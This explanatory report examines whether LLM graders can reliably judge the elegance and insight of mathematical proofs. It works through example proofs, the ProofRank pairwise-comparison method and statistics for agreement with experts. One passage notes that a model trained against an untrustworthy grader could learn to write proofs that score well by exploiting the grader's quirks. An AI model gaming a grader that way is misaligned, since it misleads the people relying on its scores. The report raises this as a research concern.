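# LLM graders and the elegance and insight of mathematical proofs: reliability and agreement with expert mathematicians

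## Why correct proofs are graded for quality, and how a language model does it

A mathematical proof argues for a statement, called a theorem, step by step from facts that mathematicians already accept. If every step follows from what came before, the proof is correct and the theorem is true. Two correct proofs of the same theorem can still differ in how easy they are to follow and how much the reader learns from them. Mathematicians call a proof elegant when its argument is simple, creative or unexpectedly efficient. They call it insightful when the reader learns more than that the theorem is true, such as why it holds or an idea that can be reused elsewhere.

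People, mostly teachers, referees and colleagues, have traditionally graded proofs on such qualities. Researchers now also use large language models (LLMs), programs like those behind ChatGPT and Claude that learn to write by training on large amounts of text. It is unclear how far to trust the models' grades.

### Two proofs of one formula

The first n whole numbers add up to n(n+1)/2. For n = 100 the sum is 5,050. Here are two ways to prove it.

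The first proof uses induction. The formula holds for n = 1, because the sum is 1 and 1·2/2 is also 1. If it holds for some number k, then 1 + 2 + ... + k = k(k+1)/2. Adding k + 1 to both sides makes the right-hand side k(k+1)/2 + (k+1), which simplifies to (k+1)(k+2)/2. That is the same formula with k + 1 in place of k. So the formula holds for 1, therefore for 2, therefore for 3, and so on.

The second pairs the terms. Call the sum S and write it twice, once forwards and once backwards:

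S = 1 + 2 + ... + (n−1) + n

S = n + (n−1) + ... + 2 + 1

Each column adds up to n + 1, and there are n columns. So 2S = n(n+1), and S is half of that.

Both proofs are complete, but the induction requires knowing the formula in advance, and its algebra doesn't show where the formula came from. A reader could discover the formula through the pairing argument, which also explains each part: n + 1 is the total of each column, n is the number of columns, and the half is there because the sum appears twice. The same method works for any evenly spaced list. In 3 + 7 + 11 + 15 + 19, each of the five columns totals 22, so the sum is half of 5 × 22, or 55.

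Most mathematicians would probably call the pairing proof more elegant and more insightful than the induction. But pairing fails for the sum of squares 1 + 4 + 9 + ... + n², because the columns no longer have equal totals, while induction confirms the formula for that sum in a few similar lines. A student who wants one technique for many problems might get more from the induction, so even in a case this simple, the ranking depends a little on what the reader wants.

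### Informal proofs and proofs that a computer checks

Both arguments above are informal proofs, written in a mix of ordinary language and symbols for a human reader who can fill in the small steps. Mathematicians mostly publish proofs of this kind. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede point out that these proofs are often incomplete and full of unstated assumptions, and fairly often contain small mistakes.

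The alternative is to write the proof in a language so strict that a computer can check every step. Lean is a programming language built for this. If a proof in Lean compiles, then barring a bug in Lean itself, each step follows from the rules of logic. Lean has a large shared library of definitions and theorems, Mathlib, so authors can cite results from it instead of proving them again. Klowden and Tao (March 2026) estimated in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* that translating a proof into Lean takes five to ten times the effort of writing the informal proof, though AI tools have been reducing that.

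A Lean certificate is strong evidence that a formal statement has been proved, but someone still has to check that the statement is the intended theorem. Klowden and Tao give the example of Fermat's last theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If the formal statement mistakenly allows a to be zero, an AI system could produce a certified "disproof" of the theorem. Lean also doesn't assess quality, so it would accept both the induction and the pairing argument without showing which is the better proof.

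### More proofs than people can read

Whether a correct proof was also illuminating mattered less when proofs were scarce. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI could still present its AI-generated results as a short selection, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. On October 6 it released hundreds at once. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, counted 722 papers. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems that OpenAI had given the model, 63% of them full solutions. About 42% came with a complete Lean certificate. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, and no community of volunteer referees reads proofs that quickly.

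On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that by the next day independent mathematicians had confirmed with several Lean checkers that all the steps were valid. However, nobody could explain the steps. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Maksym Radziwill of New York University told *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, that mathematics is really about the question "why?", and that this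 proof does not answer it at all.

This is the same complaint as the one about the induction proof, on a scale many orders of magnitude larger. The defect may not be permanent. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge himself bets that most of the length is unnecessary. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests more generally that an incomprehensible AI proof may have equivalent versions that people could follow, and that one obvious way to look for them is by size, measured against a shared library like Mathlib. Someone or something would still have to recognise the better version.

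Mathematicians can dislike a correct proof for reasons other than its length. *Beauty Is a Trap?*, by the physicist Orzel, describes a lecture by the mathematician Nikhil Srivastava, who had contributed a problem to First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research questions whose solutions their human authors have not yet published. An AI system solved his problem correctly, and he used the word "repulsed" to describe his reaction. His own proof, found with his students, makes one big jump by restating the problem in terms of a different kind of mathematical object, and the rest then feels inevitable. The AI proof was a chain of reasonable steps, but each one left him wondering why anyone would take it. Srivastava was judging the AI proof against his own, so he is not neutral, and the report is second-hand. Still, it is a rare case of an expert comparing two correct proofs of the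 same research-level result and explaining what one of them lacks.

Tao (2026) makes a similar diagnosis of AI writing in general in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the essay version of a lecture at that summer's International Congress of Mathematicians. He finds the spelling and formatting of AI proofs close to flawless, but says the text often dwells on trivialities and hurries past the new idea, or even obscures it. He expects proofs to arrive faster than anyone can verify them, then faster than anyone can write them up readably, and then faster than referees can read them. One remedy he allows for is that journals use AI tools to flag submissions for problems such as incoherent exposition, though he does not think such filters can replace human referees. The last and slowest stage, in which a field settles on a theorem's "right proof rather than its first proof", is more or less the task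 of grading for elegance and insight, and Tao considers it the least open to optimisation by AI.

### The argument that correctness is not enough

Klowden and Tao had explained the reasoning behind these complaints some months before the flood. They observe that experienced mathematicians form an impression of a proof, which they call its "smell", well before checking it. Part of a good smell is the sense that the argument explains something, giving the reader a causal narrative that shows which part is most important to the result, which part is new, and which parts are routine. None of this is part of the official rules of logic, but readers use it to judge whether an argument will extend to other settings and whether a local slip is repairable or fatal.

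Human authors, on this account, supply the narrative more or less as a by-product of writing, but training a system only to satisfy a checker does not particularly encourage it to do so. Such a system could produce what Klowden and Tao call "odorless" proofs, which look well written and pass every formal test but yield oddly little insight. As an example of correct proofs that lack elegance, they cite AlphaProof, an AI system whose solutions to problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad were formally verified but contained numerous redundant or inexplicable steps. They conclude that validity is only one component of a proof's value. That claim is enough to support grading proofs for quality, but De Toffoli and Duede go further and hold that a proof must be intelligible and provide insight to count as a proof at all, so the Riemann proof does not qualify.

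The weakest step in Klowden and Tao's argument is probably the prediction about training. It applies to systems that learn from formal correctness alone, and a developer could reward insight too. But they note that the softer aspects of mathematics are hard to verify and measure automatically, which makes them hard to train on. A trustworthy LLM grader would remove some of that difficulty, while an untrustworthy one could make matters worse, because the model would learn to produce proofs that score well, even when the scores reflect the grader's quirks.

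Some people doubt that mathematicians should indulge this taste. In the same lecture, Srivastava discussed an AI solution to a problem posed by Paul Erdős (number 1196, Orzel thinks). There were two obvious ways to start. One appealed to human mathematicians because it used attractive tricks early on, but it did not lead them to a proof. The AI solution skipped that approach and used difficult, unglamorous techniques instead. Orzel wonders how many other proofs people have missed for essentially aesthetic reasons. In *The Power of Beauty and Elegance*, by contrast, Balázs (2026) argues that a feeling for beauty has guided people through the vast number of possible theorems, and that LLMs are very far from having one.

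A reader's reply to Orzel's post partly reconciles them. If elegant approaches tend to be quick to explore, preferring them makes more sense for a person who can try only a few approaches than for a machine that can try thousands. Orzel's own account also weakens the objection as it applies to grading. Srivastava found the finished Erdős proof more pleasing than the AI solution to his own problem; it had the right sort of narrative logic. So the unattractive first move led to an attractive proof. The anecdote is evidence against choosing an approach by how attractive it looks, but not against comparing finished proofs.

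Zibrowius (2026), in *Disgusted by AI?*, points out that jobs and grants in mathematics go to whoever proves a theorem first, and hardly ever to someone who finds a nicer proof of a known result. He takes this as a reason to reconsider the profession's priorities. Because of those priorities, there are also few official records of which proofs mathematicians prefer.

### How an LLM grader works

An LLM grader is a large language model prompted to score a piece of work or to choose the better of two. It does not have to be a specialized model. The prompt contains the theorem, one or two proofs, and instructions. The model replies with a verdict, often after written reasoning.

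The instructions may include a rubric, a written list of criteria for the grader to apply. For the sum formula, the criteria for insight might be whether a reader could have discovered the formula from the proof, whether the proof shows where each part of the formula comes from, and whether the idea works on other sums. Without a rubric, the model relies on what it learned from its training text about how people use the word "insightful".

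In an absolute rating, the grader sees one proof and scores it on a fixed scale, say from 1 to 10. This takes only one call to the model per proof, but the scores are hard to compare across theorems. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) explain in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* that one problem may have a short conceptual solution while another requires heavy calculation, so a proof that looks laborious for the first may be the best possible for the second.

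In a pairwise comparison, the grader sees two proofs of the same theorem and picks the one with more of the quality being graded. Some versions also allow ties. This method needs no common scale, but it can take many comparisons; twenty proofs of one theorem, for example, make 190 pairs. A win also means little on its own, since the better of two proofs may still be poor.

Petrov and colleagues' benchmark, ProofRank, illustrates the pairwise procedure. It uses 382 competition problems at high-school level, with solutions written by various LLMs. GPT-OSS-120B, an LLM from OpenAI, grades two of the benchmark's five measures, which are how far a proof avoids brute calculation and how easy its argument is to follow. It compares two solutions to the same problem, and only if both have passed a correctness check, since a wrong proof can look simple. The solutions appear in random order because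 LLM graders tend to favour a solution for its position. A tie counts as half a win for each solution.

A statistical model known as Bradley–Terry then turns the wins into ratings. Each competing LLM gets a strength β, and the probability that LLM a beats LLM b is

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βₐ − β_b + γ))

where γ absorbs any general pull towards the solution in first place. The fitting procedure picks the values that make the observed wins most probable, and the authors report each strength as 400β + 1200. With γ set aside, a lead of 400 points means winning about 73% of the time. On ease of following, the best and worst LLMs were only 242 points apart, a preference rate of 65%.

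That spread may be narrow because the LLMs write proofs that are about equally easy to follow, or because the grader was choosing partly at random, which would also bring the ratings closer together. The ratings alone can't show which explanation is right.

An LLM grader has to be tested both for agreement with itself and for agreement with expert mathematicians. LLMs normally choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. Swapping the order of the two proofs being compared or rewording the instructions can also change the verdict. A consistent grader may still disagree with experts, since a program that always picked the shorter proof would be consistent but would measure only length. A grader whose verdicts are nearly random, however, can't agree well with experts, because it will match an expert's choice between two proofs only about half the time.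 Testing agreement with experts also requires the experts to agree with one another well enough to give the grader a standard to match.

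## What elegance, insight and clarity mean in mathematics

Two experts who disagree about which of two proofs is better may just be judging different qualities, such as how clever the argument is and how readable the writing is. Elegance, insight and clarity therefore need definitions before anyone can ask whether experts agree about them, or whether an LLM grader agrees with the experts.

An elegant proof has a simple, creative or unexpectedly efficient argument. An insightful proof shows why the theorem holds or supplies an idea that works on other problems. Clarity is how easily the intended reader can find and follow the proof's central idea. It depends on the reader, since a proof that is clear to a number theorist may confuse a student. It also depends heavily on the writing, so rewording a proof can make it clearer, but making it more elegant usually takes a different argument.

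Beauty is a broader term than elegance, which, as defined here, applies only to arguments. Jevtić, Kostić and Maksimović (2024), in *Reflecting on beauty*, distinguish the beauty of mathematical objects, of theorems and of proofs, and suggest that all three kinds come from revealing connections across mathematics. Simplicity and brevity are different from both beauty and elegance. A proof is simple if it has few ideas and few cases, and brief if it has few words. A three-line proof that cites a theorem with a book-length proof is brief, but it is simple only if the cited theorem's proof is not counted.

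### Hardy's criteria and Erdős's Book

The best-known list of criteria comes from the English number theorist G. H. Hardy, writing in 1940. One of his model examples is Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes (whole numbers above 1 divisible only by 1 and themselves). Suppose the list of primes were finite. Multiplying all the primes on it together and adding 1 would give a number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by any of them, so none of them divides it. But every whole number above 1 has a prime divisor, so the list must be missing a prime.

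Hardy argues that a serious theorem must contain significant ideas, ones that connect naturally with many others. A significant idea must be general, meaning that it is used in the proofs of many different theorems, and it must be deep. Hardy pictures mathematical ideas in layers, with the deeper ones lower down. He distinguishes depth from difficulty, since the idea of an irrational number is deeper than that of a whole number, though no mathematician now finds it hard. His example of a theorem that is not serious is that 8712 and 9801 are the only four-digit numbers that are multiples of their own reversals (8712 is 4 × 2178), which is true but leads to nothing further.

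Hardy's other three criteria are unexpectedness, inevitability and economy, which he presents as the purely aesthetic ones. In Euclid's proof, multiplying all the primes and adding 1 is unexpected, the conclusion is then inescapable, and a single line of attack is enough. Hardy disliked proofs that work through a list of cases.

Only some of this helps to rank two proofs of the same theorem. Significance mostly belongs to the theorem, so both proofs share it, although one may use a deeper or more general idea. Economy and unexpectedness do help, and they are close to elegance as defined above. Inevitability is harder to define. Every correct proof makes its conclusion inevitable, so Hardy presumably meant something more, perhaps a sense that each step had to come next. Srivastava's complaint about the AI solution to his problem was roughly that it was correct but lacked this sense.

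Paul Erdős liked to speak of "The Book", in which God keeps the best proof of every theorem, and his highest praise was to call a proof straight from the Book. When Martin Aigner and Günter Ziegler compiled their own version in 1998, they had no definite criteria for choosing proofs, and they did not limit each theorem to one. Their first chapter gives six proofs that there are infinitely many primes, and Ziegler accepted that different proofs would be perfect for different readers. A proof can also look economical because it leaves work to the reader. The first edition included John Leech's short proof that thirteen equal spheres cannot all touch another of the same size, but Aigner and Ziegler later removed it because they could not find a brief and elegant way to fill in the details it skipped.

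### Rota on elegance and enlightenment

The mathematician Rota (1997), in *The Phenomenology of Mathematical Beauty*, distinguished these concepts differently, as Inglis and Aberdein (2014) summarise in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*. He held that elegance "has to do with the presentation of mathematics" and only tangentially with its content, and that mathematicians speak of beauty in place of enlightenment. In his account, they come to understand a result slowly and painfully, later remember the understanding as sudden, and call the result beautiful. Rota thought this let them avoid the messy subject of how understanding happens. He also thought they preferred the word "beautiful" because they dislike concepts that come in degrees, as enlightenment does and beauty, in his view, does not.

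Rota would call much of what this section calls clarity "elegance", and much of what it calls insight "beauty". So an expert who follows Rota and one who follows Hardy could disagree about which proof is more "elegant" even if they agree completely about both proofs. Jevtić and colleagues report that the philosopher Cellucci prefers the term "understanding" to "enlightenment", because "enlightenment" may suggest that appreciation is instantaneous and needs no prior knowledge.

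Another dispute is whether these qualities are in the proof or in the reader. Blåsjö (2018), in *Mathematicians Versus Philosophers in Recent Work on Mathematical Beauty*, sides with Rota. He argues that the mind can play its way through a beautiful proof, while an ugly one forces it to check calculations, lists of cases and ad hoc steps without seeing the whole. He quotes a similar idea from Alan Cain, who compares some proof steps to the *deus ex machina* of Greek drama, the god lowered onto the stage to resolve the plot. Readers can verify such a step but can't see any reason for it within the proof. Blåsjö contrasts this view with that of philosophers such as Marc Lange and Ulianov Montaño, who tie beauty to properties like symmetry or a small number of steps. He is openly partisan and accuses the philosophers of wanting to explain beauty away.

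The dispute matters for LLM graders because, if elegance depends on what a human mind finds natural, the grader has to predict a human reaction. A program could in principle count steps or detect a symmetry without any information about readers, but a model might not classify a step as arbitrary when people would.

### Two meanings of insight

Philosophers have written extensively about the first half of the definition of insight, understanding why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008) traces this work to Aristotle, who separated demonstrations that something is so from demonstrations of why it is so. The ancient commentator Proclus complained that Euclid's proof that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles shows only that this is so. Euclid extends one side of the triangle and uses the new outside angle in the proof. But the sum is the same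 whether or not anyone extends the side, so the outside angle can hardly be the reason for it.

Mark Steiner gave the oldest well-known modern account of explanatory proof in 1978. He held that such a proof depends on a "characterizing property", which singles out an object within a family of similar objects. He also required the proof to generalize, meaning that varying the property while keeping the idea of the proof should produce related theorems.

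Two proofs that √2 is irrational illustrate the idea. Both show that no positive whole numbers a and b satisfy a² = 2b². The first supposes that such numbers exist, with a/b in lowest terms, and shows that a and b must both be even, which contradicts "lowest terms". The second counts prime factors. Each prime occurs an even number of times in a square, so 2 occurs an even number of times in a² and an odd number of times in 2b². A whole number breaks into primes in only one way, so a² and 2b² cannot be equal. This argument still works with 3 or 5 in place of 2, but it fails with 4, as it should, because √4 is a whole number. A reader can therefore see from the second proof which square roots are irrational, and this makes it an explanation on Steiner's account.

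Michael Resnik and David Kushner argued against Steiner that whether a proof explains depends on the context. They held that a proof explains more if it answers more of the "why" questions people ask about the theorem, and different people ask different questions. Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu pointed to a proof in real analysis that mathematicians recognise as explanatory but that doesn't fit Steiner's model.

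Lange gave up on a single pattern and described several, including symmetry. If a polynomial equation has only real coefficients, any non-real solutions come in mirror-image pairs. For example, the solutions of x² − 2x + 5 = 0 are 1 + 2i and 1 − 2i. Algebraic manipulation proves the general result but makes it look like a coincidence. Lange prefers a proof that traces the symmetry in the result to a symmetry in the set-up. The rules of complex arithmetic stay the same when −i replaces i throughout, so the mirror image of a solution must also be a solution. Critics doubt that the feature Lange picks out is really a symmetry.

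Philosophers also disagree about whether induction proofs, such as the one for the sum formula, explain the results they prove. Lange argues that they never do. An ordinary induction starts at 1 and works upwards, so if it explains anything, the case n = 1 helps to explain the case n = 5. But one could equally start at 5 and work both upwards and downwards, and then n = 5 would help to explain n = 1. Explanations shouldn't be circular, so Lange concludes that neither proof explains the result. Alan Baker replies that the two proofs need not be equally explanatory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several other objections. It therefore seems unwise to treat "induction proofs lack insight" as a fact that a competent LLM grader should know.

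The other half of the definition, an idea that works elsewhere, is separate from explanation. Steiner's requirement that a proof generalize brings the two closer, but going from √2 to √3 is a much smaller step than carrying a technique into a different kind of problem. Of the two proofs of the sum formula, pairing explains more, but induction is useful on more problems. If a rubric asks only which proof is more insightful, two careful experts can give opposite answers and both be right, so it would be better to ask separately which proof explains more and which has the more widely useful idea.

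### How mathematicians use the words

Most of the writers discussed so far relied on their own taste and examples. Inglis and Aberdein instead surveyed 255 mathematicians (146 PhD students, 23 postdocs and 86 faculty members). Each participant thought of one proof they had recently read or refereed and rated how accurately each of 80 adjectives described it, on a five-point scale from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate".

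The researchers then applied factor analysis, which finds groups of ratings that rise and fall together and treats each group as reflecting one underlying dimension, much as height, arm length and leg length all reflect body size. They found five factors. They discarded one, a collection of adjectives like "careless" and "flimsy" that hardly anyone applied to their proof, and named the other four aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision.

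The table gives the results for six of the words. A loading measures how closely a word follows a dimension, from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means no connection. The last column gives the correlation, also from −1 to 1, between ratings for that word and ratings for "beautiful".

| Word | Aesthetics | Intricacy | Utility | Precision | Correlation with "beautiful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| elegant | 0.66 | −0.28 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
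| deep | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| insightful | 0.52 | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| explanatory | 0.10 | −0.31 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| clear | 0.11 | −0.42 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| simple | −0.12 | −0.58 | 0.22 | −0.03 | 0.08 |

Surprisingly, "simple" and "beautiful" had a correlation of only 0.08 in the survey, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and "simple" and "elegant" had a correlation of only 0.15. The mathematician Michael Atiyah had called elegance "more or less synonymous with simplicity", and many others have said similar things about beauty. Inglis and Aberdein suspect that this traditional view arose because simple proofs are probably easier to remember, and so come to mind when mathematicians try to think of a beautiful proof.

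The results give Rota's views mixed support. The correlation of 0.57 between "beautiful" and "enlightening" supports him. But "beautiful" and "elegant" had the highest correlation of all 3,160 pairs of adjectives, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that elegance is mainly about presentation. The participants also didn't treat beauty as all or nothing, since 73% chose one of the three middle points of the scale for "beautiful".

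The rows for "insightful" and "explanatory" are perhaps the most useful for writing a rubric. Philosophers use "explanatory" for roughly what this section calls understanding why. The mathematicians in the survey used "insightful" partly as aesthetic praise, but hardly ever used "explanatory" that way. Swapping one word for the other in the instructions could therefore change how experts rank the same proofs. "Clear" is also far from "elegant", which supports asking about clarity separately.

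The survey suggests that an LLM grader that rewards simplicity may judge elegance poorly. By a rough conversion that assumes bell-shaped ratings, a grader that always picked the simpler of two randomly chosen proofs would pick the more elegant one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

But the survey doesn't settle the question for pairwise comparisons, because participants chose their own proofs, presumably of many different theorems. Hard theorems may have intricate, beautiful proofs, and easy theorems may have simple, dull ones. That would cancel out the correlation between simplicity and elegance across theorems, even if mathematicians usually found the simpler of two proofs of the same theorem more elegant. Testing this would require ratings of several proofs of the same theorem. The five factors also account for only 44.7% of the variation in the ratings. And since every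 participant rated a different proof, the survey shows that certain words tend to go together in one person's ratings, but not that two people would apply them to the same proof.

### A one-sentence proof that hides its idea

Hardy ranked Fermat's two-squares theorem among the finest in arithmetic. Under this theorem, every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares, such as 5 = 1² + 2² and 13 = 2² + 3². Hardy left it out of his examples because only fairly expert mathematicians could understand its proofs. In David Wells's survey of 68 mathematicians, which Inglis and Aberdein describe, some participants marked the theorem down because it lacked a simple proof.

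Zagier (1990), in *A One-Sentence Proof*, gave a proof that fits on a few lines. Let p be the prime and S the set of all triples (x, y, z) of positive whole numbers with x² + 4yz = p. The proof uses two involutions on S, which are rules that match each triple in S with a triple in S and return the original when applied twice. An involution sorts S into pairs, except for any triples it leaves unchanged. So if one involution leaves exactly one triple unchanged, S has an odd number of members, and every other involution on S must also leave at least one triple unchanged.

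The first rule sends (x, y, z) to

(x + 2z, z, y − x − z) if x < y − z

(2y − x, y, x − y + z) if y − z < x < 2y

(x − 2y, x − y + z, y) if x > 2y

The first rule leaves exactly one triple unchanged, so S has an odd number of members. The second rule swaps y and z. Since the size of S is odd, this swap must also leave some triple unchanged, and in that triple y = z. Then p = x² + 4y² = x² + (2y)², which is a sum of two squares.

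For p = 13 the set S has three members: (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). The first rule leaves (1, 1, 3) unchanged and exchanges the other two. The swap exchanges (1, 1, 3) with (1, 3, 1) and leaves (3, 1, 1) unchanged, so 13 = 3² + 4·1·1 = 3² + 2².

Nobody doubts that the proof is correct, and the Lean community's *Zagier's "one-sentence proof" of Fermat's theorem on sums of two squares* contains a computer-checked version. The proof is also much admired, and Chan (2021) recalls in *Windmills of the Minds* that it caused a sensation. It would get close to full marks for brevity, but with the same reservation as Leech's proof. Zagier leaves the reader to check that S is finite, that the first rule always produces a triple in S, that applying it twice gives back the original triple, and that it leaves exactly one triple unchanged. He calls these checks "immediate", and they are routine,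 but they take much more than one sentence.

The proof is elegant by most of Hardy's standards. Checking whether a set has an odd or even number of elements is a very simple method for such a famous theorem, and it is surprising that it works. A strict reader might mark the proof down for using a rule with three cases. Its tools are elementary but its formula is not, so whether the proof is simple depends on which of these one considers.

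The sentence does badly on clarity, at least for a first-time reader. *Every Prime ≡ 1 mod 4 Is a Sum of Two Squares* (2023) calls the rule "cryptic". A computer science blog post, *Happy St Patricks Day and Sum of Squares* (2009), says the proof clearly works when you read it carefully, "but if you look away it seems magical". The logic of odd and even sets is easy to follow. But the central idea is the first rule, which is an example of Cain's god from the machine because the sentence gives no hint of where it came from.

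The proof offers little insight into why the theorem holds. A patient reader can find where it uses the fact that p is prime. A triple that the first rule leaves unchanged must have x = y, so p = x(x + 4z), and a prime factors that way only if x = 1. But that doesn't show why such a rule should exist. Zagier himself points out that the proof also gives no method for finding the two squares. The proof is more insightful as a source of reusable ideas. Comparing two involutions on one set is a general trick, and he notes that the principle behind it is a special case of a theorem in topology, the study of shapes under continuous deformation.

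A picture makes the same proof clearer and more insightful. Chan interprets the triples as windmills: a square of side x with four rectangles, each y by z, lying along its sides like sails. The total area is x² + 4yz = p. For the triple (1, 3, 1), this is a unit square with a 3 × 1 strip along each side. The same outline is also a 3 × 3 square with a unit square sticking out of each side, which is the triple (3, 1, 1). The first rule keeps the outline and redraws the square inside it. There are only two ways to do that, so applying the rule twice gives back the original triple. The logic is the same, but the rule no longer looks arbitrary. A grader that reads only the one-sentence proof is not rating everything a mathematician might know about the argument.

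There are also quite different proofs, such as the one in *Sum of Two Squares*, which uses the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. If a prime p leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, there is a whole number n for which p divides n² + 1. For p = 13, n can be 5, since 26 is 2 × 13. In the Gaussian integers, n² + 1 factors as (n + i)(n − i). A prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors, but p divides neither n + i nor n − i, so p is not prime in the Gaussian integers. It factors as (a + bi)(a − bi), which equals a² + b². For 13, the factors are 3 + 2i and 3 − 2i.

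This proof is longer and needs more preparation, including a check that Gaussian integers factor into primes in only one way. But it shows why the remainder matters, and its method of factoring in a larger number system works on many other problems. An expert could reasonably prefer Zagier's proof for elegance and this one for insight. An LLM grader that preferred Zagier's proof on both counts might be responding to how short it is, or repeating praise for such a famous proof from its training text.

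## How agreement between graders is measured

Suppose two mathematicians each judge which proof is more elegant in the same 100 pairs. If they pick the same proof 80 times, their raw agreement rate is 80%. This is the simplest measure of agreement, but it includes agreement by chance. Two people flipping coins would also pick the same proof about 50 times. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to measuring agreement between people who label text, considers the raw rate a useful baseline but warns that it can overstate reliability.

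### Correcting for chance

The usual remedy is Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected if both graders answered at random but each still gave each answer, such as "first", as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. If the mathematicians who agreed on 80 of 100 pairs each picked the first proof half the time, Pₑ is 0.5 and κ is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6.

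Ties make agreement slightly harder to measure. When Petrov and colleagues compared the people who labeled their data, they scored each pair of verdicts 1 if they matched, ½ if only one was a tie, and 0 if they were opposite. To correct such a score for chance, we can assume that each grader declares a tie with probability t and otherwise picks a proof at random.

| What the graders do | Probability | Score |
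|---|---|---|
| Both declare a tie | t² | 1 |
| Only one declares a tie | 2t(1 − t) | ½ |
| Both pick the same proof | (1 − t)²/2 | 1 |
| They pick opposite proofs | (1 − t)²/2 | 0 |

Multiplying each score by its probability and adding the results gives t² + t(1 − t) + (1 − t)²/2 = ½ + t²/2. With a tie rate of t = 0.2, the expected agreement is 0.52. An observed agreement of 83%, which is typical of the ProofRank annotators, then becomes (0.83 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.65. If the graders declared ties half the time, the same 83% would become only 0.55. So a reader can't correct a published percentage for chance without knowing how common ties were.

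Researchers disagree about whether 0.65 is good. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) repeats the labels that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, under which 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. James notes that not all researchers accept these thresholds, and that some consider fixed thresholds too rigid for subjective tasks, which presumably include grading elegance.

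Kappa can also be misleadingly low. Suppose two experts label 100 single proofs "elegant" or "not elegant", and each calls 90 of them elegant. They both call the same 85 elegant and the same 5 not elegant, so they agree on 90. Two people labeling at random in the same proportions would agree on 82 on average, so kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. That is lower than the 0.6 for the mathematicians who agreed only 80% of the time.

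Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of translated AI benchmarks, three annotators had an average pairwise agreement of 89% on one question, but their Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two graders) was only 0.25, with a margin of error that included zero. Gwet's AC1, a measure designed for data where most labels are the same, was 0.88 for the same answers. The paradox mostly doesn't affect pairwise comparisons if the two proofs appear in random order, because the first and second proofs then each win about half the time.

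Some studies use Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of graders, even if some don't grade every item. With two graders and no missing answers, it is practically the same as kappa. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports 83% raw agreement but an alpha of only 0.48 among people who compared chatbot answers in MT-Bench, a widely used set of test conversations. If both figures describe the same verdicts, chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement. A raw rate of 83% can therefore correspond to a chance-corrected score of 0.65 in one study and 0.48 in another, so comparing raw rates across studies is risky.

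### Small samples

Expert time is expensive, so studies of proof quality tend to have few comparisons. Suppose a grader agrees with an expert on 16 of 22 pairs, or 73%. The Wilson interval gives the range of true agreement rates that are reasonably compatible with such a result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of pairs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 16/22 and n = 22, the interval is 0.69 ± 0.175, or roughly 52% to 87%. If chance agreement is 50%, kappa could be anywhere from 0.04, which is barely better than chance, to 0.74, which is about as much agreement with the expert as anyone could hope for.

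The example is realistic. Petrov and colleagues had only one annotator from outside their team, who graded 22 pairs for each quality, and they warn that the result carries substantial sampling error. With ten times as many pairs and the same rate of agreement, the interval would narrow to about 66% to 78%. Estimating the rate to within five percentage points either way takes about 300 pairs. These figures assume independent pairs, so the real uncertainty is larger if the same few proofs recur or if one expert supplies all the verdicts.

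### Comparing two rankings

Sometimes the question is whether two graders put a whole list of proofs in a similar order. Spearman's rank correlation measures this. If d is the difference between the two ranks of a proof, and there are n proofs without ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 for identical orders and −1 for exactly reversed ones. Suppose an expert ranks five proofs A, B, C, D, E, and an LLM grader ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Four proofs differ in rank by one place, so the squared differences sum to 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The two graders order 8 of the 10 possible pairs the same way.

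Rank correlation doesn't measure differences in how strict graders are. If one grader gives three proofs 9, 7 and 6 out of 10, and another gives them 6, 4 and 3, the correlation is 1 although they never give the same proof the same score. James therefore treats correlation as a sign of association rather than of reliability in the strict sense. Strictness doesn't matter for choosing the best of several proofs, but it would matter for a journal that rejected everything below 5.

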